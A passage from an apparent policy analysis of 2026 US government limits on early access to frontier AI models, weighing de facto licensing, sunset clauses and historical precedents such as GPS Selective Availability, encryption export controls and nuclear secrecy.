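Anthropic chose its first partners itself, but by the end of June the government was also deciding who could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. According to RANE, the federal government had vetted the first entities to use GPT-5.6.

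The government published no standard that an outsider could try to meet, and Just Security notes that the executive order never defines "trusted partner". A smaller company without contacts in Washington would be at a disadvantage.

Foreign organisations also risked losing access they already had. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American firms Cisco and Dragos kept their access to Mythos Preview after the June export controls, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the need for "tech sovereignty" was a prominent theme at the G7 summit that month, although foreign leaders knew that they could not rely on their own countries' models alone.

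The resentment could hurt the American firms that are supposed to benefit. The Trump administration has a programme for selling American AI to allies, but Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios that abruptly cutting off all foreign users showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. RANE warns that limits on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad. In Arthur's terms, a limit gives the head start to the firms that can still sell, which may be foreign rivals.

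### The charge of de facto licensing

In June, critics from several political camps concluded that the government had created a licensing system without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system the worst kind of licensing, imposed arbitrarily and after the fact.

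Hostility to Anthropic may also have played a part. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was already fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and sees little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt. But the government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which suggests that hostility was not the whole explanation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to show that Anthropic was not the only company affected. The government went further with Anthropic, though, by switching off its products, so it may still have been harsher with a company it disliked.

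Officials gained from having this discretion. Axios reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been out of favour in the administration until the confrontation with Anthropic restored his influence. The treasury secretary and the national cyber director were in dispute over the Treasury's role in AI policy. Companies had to deal with the personalities of individual officials as well as the rules.

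The possible abuses are more serious than anything on record. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving one political party's national committee a new model before an election and denying it to the other. The promises Anthropic disclosed mostly concern security and research. There is no public evidence of anything like the election scenario, but secret decisions would leave little evidence of abuse.

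"De facto licensing" accurately describes June 2026, because two developers needed the government's consent to sell their newest models to the public. The government seems to have kept this power after the June limits ended. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several more unreleased models.

### Signs that the market advantage is small

There is less evidence of lock-in among AI developers. OpenAI's Astra and the open-weight GLM 5.3 both arrived within five months of Mythos Preview. A developer that expects rivals to catch up within months cannot count on its lead alone to keep customers.

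A developer that withholds a model also loses money because it gives up public sales. Anthropic also paid for much of its partners' early usage, and it no longer charges vetted customers more than the public.

None of this proves that customers switch when a rival catches up. There seem to be no public figures on how many Glasswing members have moved their security work to other developers since comparable models appeared. For now, the case for lasting political advantage is stronger than that for lasting market advantage.

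### Whether open release spreads power more evenly

Supporters of limits can reply that unrestricted release also concentrates power, because large organisations are better able to use what everyone receives. Sharp and colleagues partly support this reply. They find that with open weights, the barriers to use are computing power and expertise rather than permission, and they conclude that neither open nor closed models are inherently fairer.

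Suppose a large firm can run 1,000 copies of a model and a small one can run ten. Open release preserves that hundredfold advantage, but the small firm can still run its ten copies. It could also rent the model from any of several hosting companies, and no single company could shut it out. If a limit admits only the large firm, the small one has no access at all. Open release therefore does not make firms equal, but a limit that favours large organisations makes them even less equal.

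The reply is stronger when applied to attacks. A large bank can survive a serious ransomware attack that would force a small company to close, so an open release that caused many such attacks could leave fewer companies in the market. Whether a temporary limit prevents this depends on how many attackers lack a substitute for the restricted AI and whether small firms get any protection while the limit lasts.

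### Remedies aimed at lock-in

Remedies work best early. Arthur found that once a market has tipped, a small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect and a large one may simply tip the market the other way. Help promised to excluded firms for after a limit ends could therefore come too late.

Published eligibility rules would give developers and officials less discretion. A rule might admit every hospital and water company above a certain size, and every maintainer of software with more than a million users. Rejected applicants would get written reasons and a quick appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. Court review may come too late for short limits such as the June export controls, which lasted only 18 days.

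Loesel would remove all of the government's leverage by having developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a few weeks before release. The government could warn people about a dangerous model but could not hold up its sale in exchange for favours. It also could not stop the release of a model that was too dangerous, a power that the Center for American Progress would keep in a temporary form.

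Admitting more organisations, including foreign ones, would leave fewer rivals at a disadvantage and give allies less reason to look elsewhere. It would also increase the risk of leaks. If each member had a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker in, a programme with 50 members would have about a 26% chance of at least one leak in six months, and one with 200 members about 70%. Developers can reduce the risk by giving some members only the model's results, as Anthropic does with its scanning service for business customers.

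Limits on commercial use would address the market advantage most directly. Partners could agree to use the model only to find and fix flaws, not to develop products for sale, until the public gets access. Developers could let early customers leave without penalty once the limit ends, so that rivals can compete for them. A developer's own use of a withheld model is harder to deal with. Banning the developer from using the model in AI research would remove the advantage, but the developer may need the model to build the safeguards needed to end the limit. A weaker rule could require the developer to disclose how much it uses the model in its research and to give independent researchers access on similar terms.

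## How expiry dates in law work, and what happens when they fall due

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A legislature can include one in a law that creates a power if it doubts that officials will give that power up. English statutes contained such clauses by 1500, according to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would make Congress debate the need for an army every two years and vote on it in front of the electorate.

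### What happens if nobody acts

As Gersen explains, the only formal difference between a permanent law and a temporary one is the default, or what happens if the legislature does nothing. Congress can always repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one, but passing any law is difficult, so the default often decides the outcome.

In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Suppose 55 senators want to keep a restriction and 45 want to end it. If the law has no expiry date, the restriction stays, because the 45 cannot pass a repeal. If the law expires this year, the restriction ends, because the 55 cannot pass a renewal. The expiry date determines the outcome in this way whenever between 41 and 59 senators support the restriction. In practice it does so more often, since the House and the president can also block a bill.

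A permanent law favours whoever benefits from the restriction, such as the agency that runs it or the firms with approved access, while an expiry date favours the people the law restricts. An expiry date also gives bargaining power to anyone who can block a renewal, which they can use to demand reforms or unrelated concessions.

Following the legal scholar Antonios Kouroutakis, Molloy and colleagues distinguish laws that expire automatically from laws whose expiry depends on the legislature's approval or objection. The wording matters because some clauses that look like sunset clauses still leave the law in force unless the legislature acts to end it.

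| Device | If nobody acts | Who must act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| No sunset | The rule continues | Opponents must pass a repeal |
| Fixed expiry | The rule ends | Supporters must pass a new law |
| Expiry unless renewed | The rule ends | Supporters must complete a renewal procedure, such as a single vote |
| Renewal unless the legislature objects | The rule continues | Opponents must win a vote |
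| Mandatory review | The rule continues | Opponents must pass a repeal, but have a report to cite |
| Expiry on a stated condition | Depends on the wording | Whoever decides whether the condition holds |

American pandemic laws used both dates and conditions to set when provisions expired. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, mention one provision that ended on 30 September 2020 and another that applied "during the national emergency". Under the second kind of wording, whoever can extend the emergency can also extend the law. A defensive milestone would raise the same problem, because whoever certifies it would control when the limit ends.

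A mandatory review does not by itself end a law, but Molloy and colleagues argue that an expiry date without a serious review is also a weak safeguard. Legislators may approve a law too readily because they expect to examine it later, and then hold a short, poorly attended debate. In September 2020, the British House of Commons spent 90 minutes debating whether to keep the emergency powers in the Coronavirus Act.

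### Whether temporary laws lead to better decisions

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators know more at renewal than at the start. This matters most for newly recognised risks, when there is little evidence and public fear may cause an overreaction. A temporary law lets Congress respond at once and put off a lasting commitment until people are calmer. It may also make lobbyists more honest, since they will need the same legislators' trust again. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has written a book on temporary laws. The publisher's summary in Albert's *Video Interview* describes them as a way to test rules for a set time and on a small scale.

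In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that legislators use what they learn. They can also correct a law that has no expiry date. Congress wrote a ban on HIV-positive foreign travellers into law in 1993, for example, and removed it in 2008 because scientists no longer saw a health risk. But that correction took 15 years, which also illustrates why someone might want an earlier deadline. One of Gersen's own cases supports Kysar's doubt better. Congress kept extending a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring.

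A temporary rule can also distort the evidence about its own effects. Both scholars point out that people rush to use a tax cut that may soon end, and firms may put off costly changes if they expect an environmental rule to lapse. Under a temporary limit on AI, a developer might hold back a model until the expiry date. Legislators would then learn little about how the developer would behave under a longer limit.

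Kysar's other main objection is that every expiry date gives interest groups a reason to pay for access to legislators again. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen federal tax provisions were due to expire. A 2010 congressional list contained 251.

Gersen replies that a group should pay less for a law that lasts a shorter time. Suppose a limit on AI access earns an approved firm $10 million a year, and the firm values each later year's income at 90% of the previous year's. A permanent limit is worth $100 million to the firm and a three-year limit about $27 million. But if the firm expects a 90% chance of renewal each time, the three-year limit is worth about $79 million. The expiry date then does little to reduce the firm's incentive to get the limit passed, and the firm must lobby again every three years to keep it.

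Research on American states also suggests that an expiry date has to be believable. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, concludes that sunset laws work best when renewal is an active choice and expiry is a real threat. Tennessee has one of the strictest sunset laws. Its agencies' rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. This research measures economic effects, so it is only indirect evidence about security powers.

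Supporters also say that sunsets make compromise easier, because opponents know they will get another chance to object. This can be a drawback when the law gives officials drastic powers. Molloy and colleagues borrow the phrase "spoonful of sugar" to describe how expiry dates have helped governments get terrorism laws through parliament. Backers of a law may also accept an expiry date they intend to remove. Soon after Congress passed the 2001 tax cuts, which were due to end in 2010, the House voted to make part of them permanent.

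Underhill and Ayres tested whether sunset clauses affect compromise by showing 1,639 American adults a proposed law on drug overdoses or public health insurance. Some versions had no sunset, some expired on a fixed date, and some would expire or continue depending on an evaluation. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to back conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to back liberal ones. Members of Congress bargain with each other and may react differently from survey respondents.

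Gersen's and Kysar's views conflict less when applied to AI limits than to taxes. Gersen recommends temporary laws for new risks, while Kysar recommends a general presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. A limit adopted because of a sudden jump in hacking ability would fall into both categories. Kysar also warns that people may underreact when evidence is mixed. Legislators might therefore let a limit expire too early if few attacks had come to light, even if defences were still weak.

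### Four laws that reached their expiry dates

In 2007, Gersen knew of no comprehensive study of what happens to temporary laws, and there still seems to be no general count of how often Congress renews them. Gersen found examples of temporary laws that expired and others that were repealed early, renewed quickly, debated at length or made permanent.

Programmes that put expiry dates on whole classes of rules have a mixed record. About half of American states adopted some form of sunset law in the late 1970s, but the legal scholar Guido Calabresi complained that these laws abolished only trivial regulations. Australia makes most government regulations expire after ten years, and an official review judged the system effective overall. These programmes mostly cover routine rules, however. Four American laws on security and weapons are closer to the limits governments might place on AI.

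Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set about half of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, it made most of them permanent in March 2006. It kept expiry dates on the powers to collect business records and to follow a suspect from one phone to another, and on a related power from 2004. Congress extended these three several times. They lapsed for about a day in June 2015, before a new law revived them and ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, and the two houses failed to agree on a renewal after President Trump threatened a veto. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the lapse.

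Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains that every renewal set a new expiry date, and that Congress generally reformed the programme through these renewals. In 2024, for instance, Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into law. The FBI's count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though the renewal can't explain the whole fall because the FBI already had those rules.

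The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran until April 2026. Congress postponed the expiry by a few weeks, then let the law lapse on 12 June. This was the first lapse since 2008, according to the privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Unrelated disputes had made a deal harder. Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte was in line to become acting director of national intelligence, and Trump tied his support to an election bill, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), in the newsletter of the trade association ASA.

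Surveillance continued after Section 702 was repealed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and a court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In November, senior intelligence and justice officials asked Congress to restore the law. By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to add it to the annual defence bill, and more than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it without a proper debate.

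**The assault weapons ban.** In 1994, Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, but the extension was an amendment to a bill that then failed. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban ended that September. Gersen cites press reports that blamed lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics. Without the expiry date, the ban would probably have survived, because its opponents lacked a Senate majority, let alone the 60 votes needed for a repeal.

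The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the US government restrict exports of technology with military uses. When it expired in August 1994, President Clinton declared a national emergency and continued the controls under a separate law on emergency economic powers. Congress revived the act for about nine months from late 2000, and when it lapsed again in 2001, President Bush also used emergency powers. The controls rested on those powers for about 23 of the 24 years to 2018, when Congress passed a permanent replacement. A national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, but this doesn't require a vote in Congress, so successive presidents could keep the controls going.

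### Why some powers end and others continue

In three of these cases, officials could continue much of their work after the law lapsed. Existing investigations continued under the PATRIOT Act powers, court orders kept Section 702 collection going, and presidents used emergency powers in place of the export law. These arrangements prevent a sudden gap, but they make it easier for Congress to miss a deadline because little changes when the law lapses. The assault weapons ban had no substitute and is the only one of the four rules that ended completely with its law.

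Organised interests probably mattered too. Gun owners and manufacturers had a strong reason to oppose the ban, while its benefits were spread across the public. The foreigners whose messages Section 702 covers cannot vote in American elections, and intelligence agencies could tell Congress what they would lose without the law. These advantages helped the agencies win renewals for 18 years, but did not protect them from a dispute over an appointment and an election bill.

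A temporary law's supporters may also grow stronger while it is in force. An article by Eyal-Cohen, summarised on TaxProf Blog (2020), describes a subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until repeal became very difficult. Some effects can remain after a law expires. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws also change behaviour that does not depend on enforcement. For example, a developer might keep vetting customers after the law stopped requiring it.

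No finding that the danger was over led Congress to let any of the four laws lapse. An AI limit could likewise end too early if developers losing sales blocked its renewal, or too late if approved firms lobbied to extend it. If officials can impose the same limit through export controls, the limit may continue after the law expires.

### Expiry dates in AI bills

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan announced in 2026, would be the first comprehensive federal law on AI. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, most of its major provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

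| Provision | What it would do | If it expired |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre | Fund research and model testing at $100 million a year | CAISI would lose its mandate in law |
| Transparency and audits | Make large developers publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors | Developers would no longer have to do so |
| Limits on state laws | Stop states from regulating AI development | States could regulate it again |
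| Access for defenders | Make large developers give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models | Maintainers would lose the guarantee |

None of these provisions restricts who may use a model. The last one requires developers to give defenders access, so its expiry could leave some defenders with less. The clause on CAISI ends the agency's mandate, but the agency might stay open because it existed before the draft. Only the limits on state laws work like the temporary restrictions in the other cases, and they restrict state legislatures.

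Cato mainly worries that the draft would create a complex system and then dismantle it after a short time. Three years is also a short trial, because the audits would start a year after the law passed and take place every six months. Congress would have results from at most four or five rounds when it had to decide on renewal. An expiry date would still give Congress a chance to correct mistakes in untested rules.

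Shortening a temporary measure does not always win over its opponents. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Two senators negotiated a five-year version, but the deal collapsed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The powers the federal government used to restrict AI in 2026 have no comparable expiry date. The 2018 export-control law is permanent, and Trump's June executive order on early access to new models has no end date either. If Congress passed the draft bill and later let it lapse, the public could lose the safety reports and independent audits while officials kept the power to block a model's export.

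## Past technology restrictions and what ended them

Congress let surveillance and firearms laws lapse without concluding that the danger was over. Officials and scientists have also restricted particular technologies, usually without an expiry date. At least one of those restrictions ended after a defence was ready. From 1990 to 2000, the US military made the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate for civilians. It stopped once it had shown that it could block the signals in a single region instead.

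### GPS Selective Availability

Selective Availability, the feature that degraded GPS, altered the satellites' clock signals and orbital data in a coded way. Military receivers could undo the changes, but a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the Defense Department reasoned that an enemy using the unaltered public signal could have found positions to within about 30 metres, nearly matching the 21 metres specified for American forces.

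The US Department of Defense restricted GPS to preserve a military lead. Officials feared that enemies would use GPS to aim weapons, a concern that resembles attacker advantage, but the idea of keeping a restriction until a defence was ready came later.

The restriction soon hindered the troops it was supposed to help. According to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, the military introduced the GPS errors in March 1990 but removed them that September for the war against Iraq, because too few American troops had receivers that could correct for them. The military reintroduced the errors in July 1991.

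Civilians also found a way round Selective Availability, the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal. A "differential" station compares its known location with the position calculated from GPS signals, then broadcasts the correction to nearby receivers. By 1995, commercial differential services gave positions to within about a metre in most populated parts of the world. The National Research Council concluded that Selective Availability would soon be essentially ineffective against precision attacks, since any enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also set up a differential station. The Defense Department replied that enemies were more likely to use the uncorrected signal, which took less effort, and that its forces could jam or destroy the stations.

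The council's committee also found that the military lacked adequate means to stop an enemy from using GPS. It still recommended turning the errors off immediately and disabling the feature after three years. It thought the restriction no longer protected much, so there was little reason to keep it until the military had better means.

In February 1996, Congress barred the Pentagon from degrading the civilian GPS signal after 1 May unless it submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces without disrupting other users, according to the notes to the United States Code's *Global Positioning System* (2010). The plan had to include a date by which this would work. The degradation, known as Selective Availability, continued after May, so the Pentagon presumably submitted a plan. That March, the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) had announced that the government intended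 to end Selective Availability within a decade, while giving the military enough time and resources to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide every year whether to continue it. A 1997 law then made the defence secretary responsible for developing measures that would make continuous degradation unnecessary.

The US government stopped deliberately adding errors to GPS signals on the night of 1 May 2000, six years early. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, described the process at that day's White House *Press Briefing* (2000). He had asked the military's joint staff for a plan in December 1998, and working groups studied the question until they reported in February 2000, shortly after the final test of regional blocking. Money said that the government had always meant to wait until it could counter an adversary's use of GPS, and that nothing else had held up the decision.

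The president's advisers gave other reasons in memos that the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) has released. They wrote that enemy weapons using GPS had not appeared as expected. They quoted Defence Secretary William Cohen's finding that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility", far outweighed by the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS. They also hoped that ending it would discourage Europe from building a rival system, Galileo. Three days later, an official at the press briefing said that other countries' systems were "not really a driver" of the decision. Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) reports that some people suspected the decision was a favour to Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign.

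Defensive readiness was probably not the only reason for ending the restriction, but it probably determined the timing. The substitutes and a strong commercial case already existed in 1995, yet the government waited five more years and then acted within three months of the final test. This account is weaker because it comes from the department that set the condition. Arthur Money refused to say how regional blocking worked, so outsiders could not check whether the military had met the condition or could have met it sooner.

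The 2000 decision was also reversible. Clinton ordered the Pentagon not to do anything that would prevent it from degrading GPS signals again. The government left the feature off after the September 2001 attacks but could still have used it. Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007) reports that an advisory board led by a former defence secretary urged the Pentagon in 2007 never to use it. That September, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*.

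A limit on AI would be harder to end than the limit on GPS accuracy. The government owned the GPS satellites and could have restored the signal errors if it had misjudged the threat, but nobody can recall published model weights. The government also needed to prepare only its own forces, while defences against AI-assisted hacking depend on thousands of hospitals, utilities and software maintainers. Attackers' tools also improve every few months.

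### Export controls on encryption

The US government treated encryption as a munition after the Second World War and restricted its export. It wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and later also to stop criminals and terrorists from hiding theirs from police. These controls are a poor match for the argument about attacker advantage, because encryption mainly defends the people who use it.

Export controls on cryptography also weakened security within the United States. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and found it expensive to build a separate version for the domestic market, so many companies sold the weaker product to everyone. A 1992 deal made it easier to export software with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer of the time could crack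 in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computer roughly 5,500 years.

In 1996, the Clinton administration tried to tie looser export controls to a milestone that would have helped eavesdroppers. Companies could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Businesses and privacy groups objected to the government's role in deciding who would hold the keys. In 1998, the administration dropped the key recovery requirement for 56-bit products and loosened the controls anyway. In September 1999, it announced that companies would be able to export products of any key length to most private customers after a technical review. The rules took effect in January 2000, and the administration loosened them further that October.

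Foreign competition was one reason for the change. Commerce Secretary William Daley said the new rules adjusted to "marketplace realities" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2000). US export law required officials to consider whether buyers could get comparable products elsewhere, but the administration had exempted encryption from this requirement by presidential order in 1996. Even after the change, the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) maintained that the remaining controls worked, because most advanced suppliers were in countries that shared American security concerns.

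Lawsuits added pressure. In May 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the export rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech. The case concerned source code, the human-readable form of a program, so the ruling would not necessarily have freed ordinary commercial products from the rules. The court withdrew the opinion two weeks after the September announcement to rehear the case.

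Congress also threatened the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that three House committees approved a bill to loosen them, while two committees responsible for defence and intelligence approved much stricter versions. Neither version became law. Commercial pressure probably mattered most, because it drove both the bills and the argument about foreign competition. The lawsuits gave the government another reason to settle the dispute on its own terms.

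The agencies that had wanted the controls were not ready to lose them. When the White House announced the new policy, deputy defence secretary John Hamre said the national security establishment still had "a lot of work" to do to live with strong encryption, according to Nextgov's *White House shifts encryption strategy* (1999). The administration proposed money for an FBI centre to help police deal with encrypted evidence, but it loosened the rules without waiting for the centre to succeed.

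### Export thresholds for powerful computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also restricted exports of powerful computers, which could help a rival design nuclear weapons or break codes. They again did so to keep a military lead, not to allow time for a defence to be developed.

US export rules for computers set a speed above which an exporter needed a licence. In 1995, advisers to the Clinton administration said that a useful threshold had to be higher than the speed of machines that buyers could easily get without a licence, and that some important military task had to require a machine faster than the threshold. As ordinary computers improved, the lowest threshold that officials could enforce rose. If it passed the speed needed to design a bomb, the rules no longer kept that task out of reach.

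The export-control threshold for computers sold to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose from 7,000 million operations a second in 1996 to 190,000 million in 2002. It doubled about every 15 months, roughly as fast as computers were improving. Buyers could also link several uncontrolled machines to do the work of a faster one. Substitutes therefore explain most of the loosening, although computer makers also lobbied for it. In 2001, Congress's audit office said the government had not adequately justified the latest relaxation, so officials had apparently not established that the military risk was gone.

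In practice, the rules delayed foreign buyers' access to each new level of performance, while the fastest machines stayed restricted. The United States tightened controls again in October 2022, when it imposed broad new limits on China's access to advanced chips and supercomputers, partly because of their use in military AI.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing genes. They were worried about accidents, so this case provides little evidence about deliberate attackers.

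The biologists said in advance that the moratorium would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the organisms from spreading. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, including secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. Better containment was part of the reason for ending the moratorium, but in 1975 much of it was still only planned. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not certify the first specially weakened strain until late 1976.

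In June 1976, NIH turned the precautions into binding rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them in stages from 1978. By the early 1980s, it had exempted most experiments, mainly because of new evidence about the danger. Tests showed that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In another experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the viral DNA was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

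Scientists learned more from those experiments than they would have from a few years without an accident, because the experiments tested specific steps by which an accident could cause harm. The hope of selling products such as insulin made relaxing the restrictions more attractive, but doing so would have been much harder to defend without the evidence.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

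In late 2011, news spread that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, and people worried about both accidents and misuse. The following January, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work to give governments time to review their policies and scientists time to explain the benefits. The pause lasted a year. The researchers ended it in January 2013, saying it had served its purpose in many countries, although those with American funding still had to wait for new US rules.

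In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy, and it ended in December 2017, when a framework for reviewing each risky proposal was ready.

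The government had set a condition for ending the pauses that it could meet by writing a policy. Neither pause ended because vaccines or air filtration had improved. A better review process can prevent some dangerous experiments, but it does not help people survive if a virus escapes.

Restrictions returned in May 2025, when President Trump paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that could make a pathogen more harmful and have serious consequences for society. The pause was to last until a new policy replaced the 2024 one. Officials had 120 days to write it but missed the September deadline. The order followed years of argument over whether the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, so politics can bring back a restriction as well as end one.

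### Sorting the reasons

| Restriction | Start | Original ground | Exit rule written in advance? | What ended or loosened it | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS Selective Availability | 1990 | Keep a military lead in accuracy | Not at first; from 1996, military readiness within a decade | Ability to block signals regionally, and little military value left | 10 years, with a break in 1990–91 |
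| Encryption export controls | After 1945 | Protect eavesdropping | Only for products with key recovery, from 1996 | Commercial pressure, foreign products, lawsuits | About 50 years before the main loosening |
| Computer export thresholds | Cold War | Hinder weapons design and codebreaking | No | Faster machines became widely available | Decades, with controls remaining at higher speeds |
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | 1974 | Prevent accidents | Yes, better evaluation or containment | Agreement on precautions | 7 months for most experiments |
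| Recombinant-DNA rules | 1976 | Prevent accidents | No fixed end, but regular revision | Evidence that the risk was lower | About 6 years before most exemptions |
| Flu researchers' pause | 2012 | Prevent accidents and misuse | Yes, 60 days | Researchers judged that it had served its purpose | 1 year |
| US pathogen funding pause | 2014 | Mainly prevent accidents | Yes, a new policy | New review framework | 3 years |
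| Renewed funding pause | 2025 | Mainly prevent accidents | Yes, a new policy due in 120 days | No policy by the deadline | Longer than the planned 120 days |

Maturing defences were the main reason a restriction ended in only one case, GPS. They also contributed to the end of the recombinant-DNA moratorium, if a detailed containment plan counts as a defence.

A reassessment of the danger explains the later relaxation of the DNA rules and contributed to the GPS decision. For AI, the equivalent would be good evidence that a feared capability gives attackers little practical help. Such evidence could justify lifting a limit even if defences had not improved.

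Computer thresholds changed mostly because substitutes spread. This also partly explains why encryption policy changed and why OpenAI ended its limit on GPT-2. When substitutes are available, a restriction stops working whether or not defenders are ready, so its end is not evidence of safety.

Political change, including pressure from business, was probably the most important reason for loosening encryption controls. The pathogen pauses are a weaker example of restrictions ended by political change, because officials and researchers lifted them after a policy review.

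This sorting relies heavily on officials' own explanations, and they had reason to choose flattering ones. At the GPS briefing, officials played down competition from Galileo, which the president's advisers had just raised in a secret memo. Without the declassified file, a defensive milestone would seem to explain more of the GPS decision than it did.

### Why these cases are not a sample

These restrictions are famous partly because they ended or because people fought over them. If 20 of 100 restrictions have ended, and historians write about ten of those 20 but only two of the 80 still in force, then ten of the twelve restrictions in the histories (83%) will have ended, compared with 20% of all restrictions. Some long-lasting restrictions, such as the controls on nuclear information, are also famous, so the bias could run the other way.

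Hindsight also distorts the record, because a restriction that prevents an attack may look unnecessary when no attack occurs. People now remember the fears about recombinant DNA as exaggerated because no disaster followed, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the early precautions.

A fairer estimate would start from a complete list made before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers could draw a few hundred items at random from the 1990 American export control list and record which ones officials later removed, when, and for what stated reason. They would have to separate removals from transfers between lists, since officials moved most commercial encryption to a different control list in 1996 but still restricted its export.

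The GPS case shows that a government can tie a restriction to a defensive milestone, meet the milestone and end the restriction early. Because it is only one case, it gives almost no information about how often this happens.

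## Nuclear secrecy after the Manhattan Project

In 1946, Congress tied a restriction on nuclear information to a milestone too, but the world never reached it. Congress loosened the restriction anyway, for commercial and diplomatic reasons, and much of the secrecy around nuclear weapons has lasted eighty years.

During the Second World War, the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, hid the project from Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Congress. They wanted to keep a weapon from rivals, not to give defenders time, so their secrecy is only partly comparable to limits on AI access meant to offset an attacker advantage. But the scientists who planned the end of wartime secrecy had to decide how long withholding a dangerous capability would help.

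### Deciding what to release in 1945

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government published an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, every item Smyth included had to pass three tests.

1. It helped readers understand the project, or was truly useful to American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it or could work it out.
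3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a team of 15, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The last test is much like Commey's question about how soon attackers can find a substitute for a restricted AI model, because a secret was not worth keeping if a small team could rediscover it in a year.

The Smyth Report also helped protect the remaining secrets, because it made clear to project staff what they could and could not discuss. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, warned in the foreword of severe penalties for anyone who disclosed or obtained further information, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Energy Department history. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, estimated that the report would save a foreign programme three months at most. David Lilienthal, the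 first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, still considered the report a serious breach of security.

In November 1945, Groves asked the physicist Richard Tolman to draft a policy for everything else. Tolman's committee, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, sorted the project's information into three classes.

| Class | Contents | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Basic science with little direct use in producing or using bombs | Immediately |
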